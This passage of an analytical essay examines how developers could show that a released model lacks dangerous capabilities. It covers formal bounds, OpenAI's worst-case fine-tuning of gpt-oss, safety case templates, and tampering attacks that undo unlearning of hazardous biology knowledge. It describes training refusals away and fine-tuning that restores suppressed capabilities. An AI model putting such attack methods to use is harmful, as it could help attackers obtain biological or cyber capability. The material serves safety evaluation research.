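A proof about the finished weights could address the capability directly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, produced proofs of this kind, though they proved that models *can* do a task. Each of their 151 tiny transformers, with one layer and one attention head, read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and named the largest. For given weights and a given distribution of inputs, they proved statements of the form

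average score ≥ *b*.

A computer can check all of the about 16.8 million possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the models' exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. A proof that used part of this explanation needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed 95.3% accuracy, while one that used more of it needed about two million and guaranteed 70.2%.

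The guarantee weakens because the proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. These assumptions accumulate from one component to the next, so the guarantee can become worthless even when the unexplained parts hardly affect the model. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since extended the approach to modular addition and other group operations, which are still very small problems. It identifies writing the proofs by hand as the main obstacle for larger models, and explores making this easier with crosscoders, tools that extract interpretable features from a model's activations. Making proofs easier to write would not by itself stop the worst-case assumptions from accumulating.

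Other recent work proves narrower statements about a model's internals. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify how attention behaves for all inputs within a small distance of a chosen input. A proof that a model lacks a capability would have to cover far more inputs.

To prove that a model lacks a capability, a developer would need an upper bound, showing that the model's average score is *at most* some number. Gross and colleagues' template allows any score with a formal definition, so in principle it covers this case. For example, proving that a model's error rate is at least 99% also proves that its accuracy is at most 1%. But nobody has a formula for whether an answer would help a novice grow a pathogen. The proof would also have to reverse the usual worst-case assumption and treat every unexplained part of the model as helping with the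 dangerous task. The developer would therefore have to rule out every route to the capability, including backups like those in GPT-2 Small.

An upper bound on a network's accuracy is easy to prove when necessary information can't reach the output. Suppose a network for the largest-number task has separate weights for reading each of the four numbers, and a developer sets the weights for the first number to zero. The network can then do no better than to name the largest of the other three, which is right for 75.8% of inputs. This limit holds whatever the remaining weights are. Stored knowledge is harder to rule out, because the developer would have to show that the remaining weights don't contain it.

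Even this simple bound depends on the distribution of inputs. If the largest number never comes first, the same network could score 100%. An upper bound on average accuracy also allows rare successes. With an average accuracy of 0.01% over 16.8 million inputs, the network still succeeds on about 1,700, and an attacker may need only one. For a language model, the developer would want a bound that holds for every prompt, including prompts that contain the missing knowledge.

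The bound also applies only to the weights in the proof. If someone retrains the zeroed weights, the network can read the first number again and the 75.8% limit no longer holds. To cover later training, a theorem would have to limit the score of every model an attacker could reach from the released weights within a stated budget, using any training data. It could not hold for an unlimited budget because, as Proud and Fram point out, the attacker could always train a model from scratch.

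## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

No one has yet proved a limit on what someone could train a released model to do, so a developer has to estimate that limit by attacking the model. OpenAI did this before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other models. They wanted to know how capable an attacker could make the model with further training, and whether that was too capable to release, but they did not claim to have deleted either capability.

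OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after a release the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. By March 2026, people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from one site, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what it can do once someone has trained the refusals away.

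### Training the model for harm

gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion weights. OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data for harmful material, roughly halving the amount used from several biology-related datasets, and had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could do a lot of extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch. The budget is more than ten thousand times the roughly $80 it took to restore the filtered protein models.

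The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. In early experiments, the model had been furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The team therefore trained it to find errors that o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, had inserted into protocols from the internet.

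For cybersecurity, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a system or crack a code to find hidden text. The model had a terminal with hacking tools and a web browser that blocked sites with published solutions.

### The scores and the threshold

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so o3 served as a point of comparison. The table shows how gpt-oss did on the four main biology tests after the extra training.

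| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | 20% | Above the baseline, below o3 |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a high-scoring individual | Between the two baselines, one point above o3 |
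| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published protocol | 54% | Below the baseline and o3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3 |

OpenAI also tested the final release version, and in that comparison o3 came first on Tacit Knowledge as well. The released gpt-oss scores about 0% on Gryphon Free Response because it refuses every question, but the retrained version beat the expert baseline.

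The retrained model did not always score clearly below o3. On four further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved little. On professional-level challenges, the model scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. In 74% of attempts, the model did not try to browse. Its failures came mostly from managing its time badly, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

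OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even after this training, gpt-oss did not reach High in either field. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI had not retrained those models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably understates what attackers could already do without gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

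### Weak points in the test

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how far o3 was below the High thresholds.

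METR also pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA. The case that o3 was safe, and therefore that gpt-oss was too, depended heavily on o3's weakness at one skill, finding errors in protocols. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench as a second measure of that skill, and o3 fell short of the experts there too. The second result makes the evidence of this weakness more reliable, but a novice with a competent human adviser might not need the model for troubleshooting.

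The most important gap in the test is that Wallace and colleagues did not retrain gpt-oss on the documents the filter had removed, whereas Maiwald and colleagues did this with their protein models. Wallace and colleagues list such retraining as a step that might have raised the scores further. However, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. They therefore suggest that an attacker might gain little by adding more biology text.

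That inference is weak. Halving some datasets may leave a model with several accounts of each fact, while the missing documents could still contain details that appear nowhere else. The two models may also differ in other ways. Casper and colleagues cite the result as a case where filtering failed, and contrast it with O'Brien and colleagues' success with a stricter filter. They think the details of the filter may matter a great deal.

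### An inability claim, step by step

OpenAI's reasoning is an inability claim, and its weak points are easier to find when someone writes out the whole argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, do this for cyberattacks. Their template has four main levels:

1. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Risk models break this claim into particular dangers. Each one names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers test at least the easiest ones, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
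3. Proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, stand in for each danger. The developer sets a score that would indicate a real increase in what the attacker could do.
4. Evaluation results show that the model stays below that score, and further evidence shows that the testers got the best out of it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact, and an argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. The arguments are often the weakest part. For example, going from "the model failed these challenges" to "the model can't help attack a power station" assumes that the challenges resemble the attack.

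Goemans and colleagues want developers to list the ways a case could fail, which they call *defeaters*. For example, commercial pressure could lead a developer to choose tasks the model does badly, or a government's hackers might use a private database of software flaws to train the model better than the evaluators could.

The next table sets out OpenAI's case in this form and shows what a developer would need if the case depended on removal.

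| Part of the case | gpt-oss | A model with a capability removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Further training does not bring the model to High | The same claim, since deletion matters only if it limits what an attacker can do |
| Setting | Public weights, a web browser and a terminal | The same tools, plus documents containing the removed knowledge |
| Attacker's budget | At least a million dollars of computing, expert skill and specialised data | A stated budget, with tests that use all of it |
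| Evidence | Scores after training, compared with o3, experts and other open models | Scores after retraining, compared with a never-taught model given the same training |
| Known ways to fail | Small datasets, simple tools, filtered documents left out, unrepresentative tests | All of these, plus knowledge that the edit hid from the attacks in the test |

A removal result supports only the last of the template's four levels. A low score after unlearning is evidence that the delivered model fails the proxy tasks, and a low score after retraining is evidence that it still fails them after that particular attack. Neither score shows that the tasks represent the danger or that the developer has thought of every danger.

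An edit that retraining easily reverses may not belong in an inability case. Goemans and colleagues define inability as lacking a capability even without safeguards, and they use *control* for arguments that depend on safeguards. Suppressed knowledge is still in the model, so the suppression works like a safeguard. A company that keeps its weights private could rely on suppression in a control argument, but if the weights are released, anyone who downloads them can remove it. Filtering the training data fits an inability case better because it leaves less hidden knowledge to uncover, though the developer still has to show that teaching the model the missing knowledge would exceed the attacker's budget.

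OpenAI's case also depends on comparing gpt-oss with o3. Lee, Zhu and colleagues observe that developers often infer that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline that nobody has formally certified. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would probably have misjudged gpt-oss in the same direction.

### How far attacks on weights bound prompts

Testers can never try every prompt, so a developer who keeps the weights private also has to show that the tests were thorough. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing such models with attacks stronger than any their users could carry out. If a model stays safe when testers change its weights or activations, a prompt they didn't try is less likely to make it behave unsafely.

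Researchers used eight unlearning methods to suppress hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. A public TAR model brought the total to 65 models. They then ran 11 attacks on each model, five that used only prompts and six that altered the model. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the unedited model and for the best version from four of the methods.

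| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack that altered the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Each fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points. Representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, best combined low WMDP accuracy with preserved general ability, and a tester who tried only these prompts would have judged it very secure. TAR resisted the attacks best, but as in other durability tests, the model had lost much of its ability to write fluent answers.

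For each model, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning attacks with the best prompt attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper bound. It fell short of the private attack on five of the 65 models, or about 8%. Even on the unedited Llama, the best prompt attack reached 75%, compared with 71% for the best attack that altered the model. All 65 models came from one original model, and many were successive versions from the same training run, so they are not 65 independent confirmations.

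Prompts raised the representation-rerouting model's accuracy by two points, while altering the model raised it by 40, so a low score under prompting is very weak evidence of how a model will score once people can change its weights. Some developers have nonetheless tested only with prompts. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include attacks on the weights.

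### Sixty failed attempts

Suppose a developer makes 60 independent attempts to restore a removed capability, and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

The developer can therefore say that the success rate is probably below about 5%. More exactly, if the rate were any higher, 60 straight failures would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit. For one of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, 30 independent failures would give a limit of about 9.5%.

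A limit of 5% is not very reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate were 4.9%, another 60 attempts would give the attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 consecutive failures.

The limit also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the original 60, whereas an adaptive attacker studies each failure and changes the next attempt. For example, if all 60 attempts used a learning rate that was too low, an attacker who raised it might succeed every time, and the 60 failures would be no evidence about that attack. Project Naptime's better tooling similarly raised GPT-4 Turbo's cybersecurity score. A sample of today's methods also cannot represent methods invented later.

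Attempts can also fail together for a shared reason. Sixty answers from one retrained model all depend on a single attempt at retraining. Wallace and colleagues describe one main training run for biology, so their hundreds of test questions measure that run's result precisely but don't show how much another run might achieve. Independent training runs would be better evidence, but few developers could afford 60 at this budget.

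When the team estimated how far repeated tries would raise the cybersecurity scores, they allowed for this kind of dependence. They modelled the share of challenges solved at least once in *k* tries as

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the success rate of one try. If α is 1, the tries are independent, and a smaller α means that they tend to fail together. With *p* at 10%, for example, 12 independent tries would solve about 72% of the challenges, but with α at 0.5 they would solve only about 31%.

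They fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought that many tries might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The estimate extends well beyond the number of tries they ran, and the formula assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge.

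### Why the claim should expire

OpenAI's result supports the claim that in August 2025, an attacker with this budget, these datasets and OpenAI's training methods would probably not have brought gpt-oss to High. Attackers can now do more with the same weights. The team used o3 to make training data, and an attacker can now use much stronger models. Some of gpt-oss's failures came from mishandling tools and time limits, which better software around the model might prevent. As computing gets cheaper, people with less money can also afford the same attack.

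Frontier models have also become more capable since the test. In 2025 Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. A year later OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 Sol model as High, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Scoring below o3 would now show only that a model is well behind the frontier.

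Two other open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, and they made it look like a smaller addition to what attackers already had. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach the High risk level without any one of them making a clear jump. A developer therefore has to check the absolute level of danger as well as how much each release adds.

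Goemans and colleagues propose that developers monitor new threats, revise the safety case when circumstances change, and keep an emergency plan for taking the model offline. After releasing open weights, a developer can still revise the case but can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. They say an open release may therefore need more foresight. In practice, the developer would have to test against a larger budget than today's attackers have, or require scores far enough below the threshold to leave room for future improvements in attackers' methods and data.

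Releasing a model in stages gives a developer more time to find out whether the claim holds. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which Thinking Machines Lab published after releasing its open-weight Inkling models, favours staged release and research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. While users have only limited access, the developer can repeat the attacks with new tools and data, and can still withdraw the model if one succeeds.
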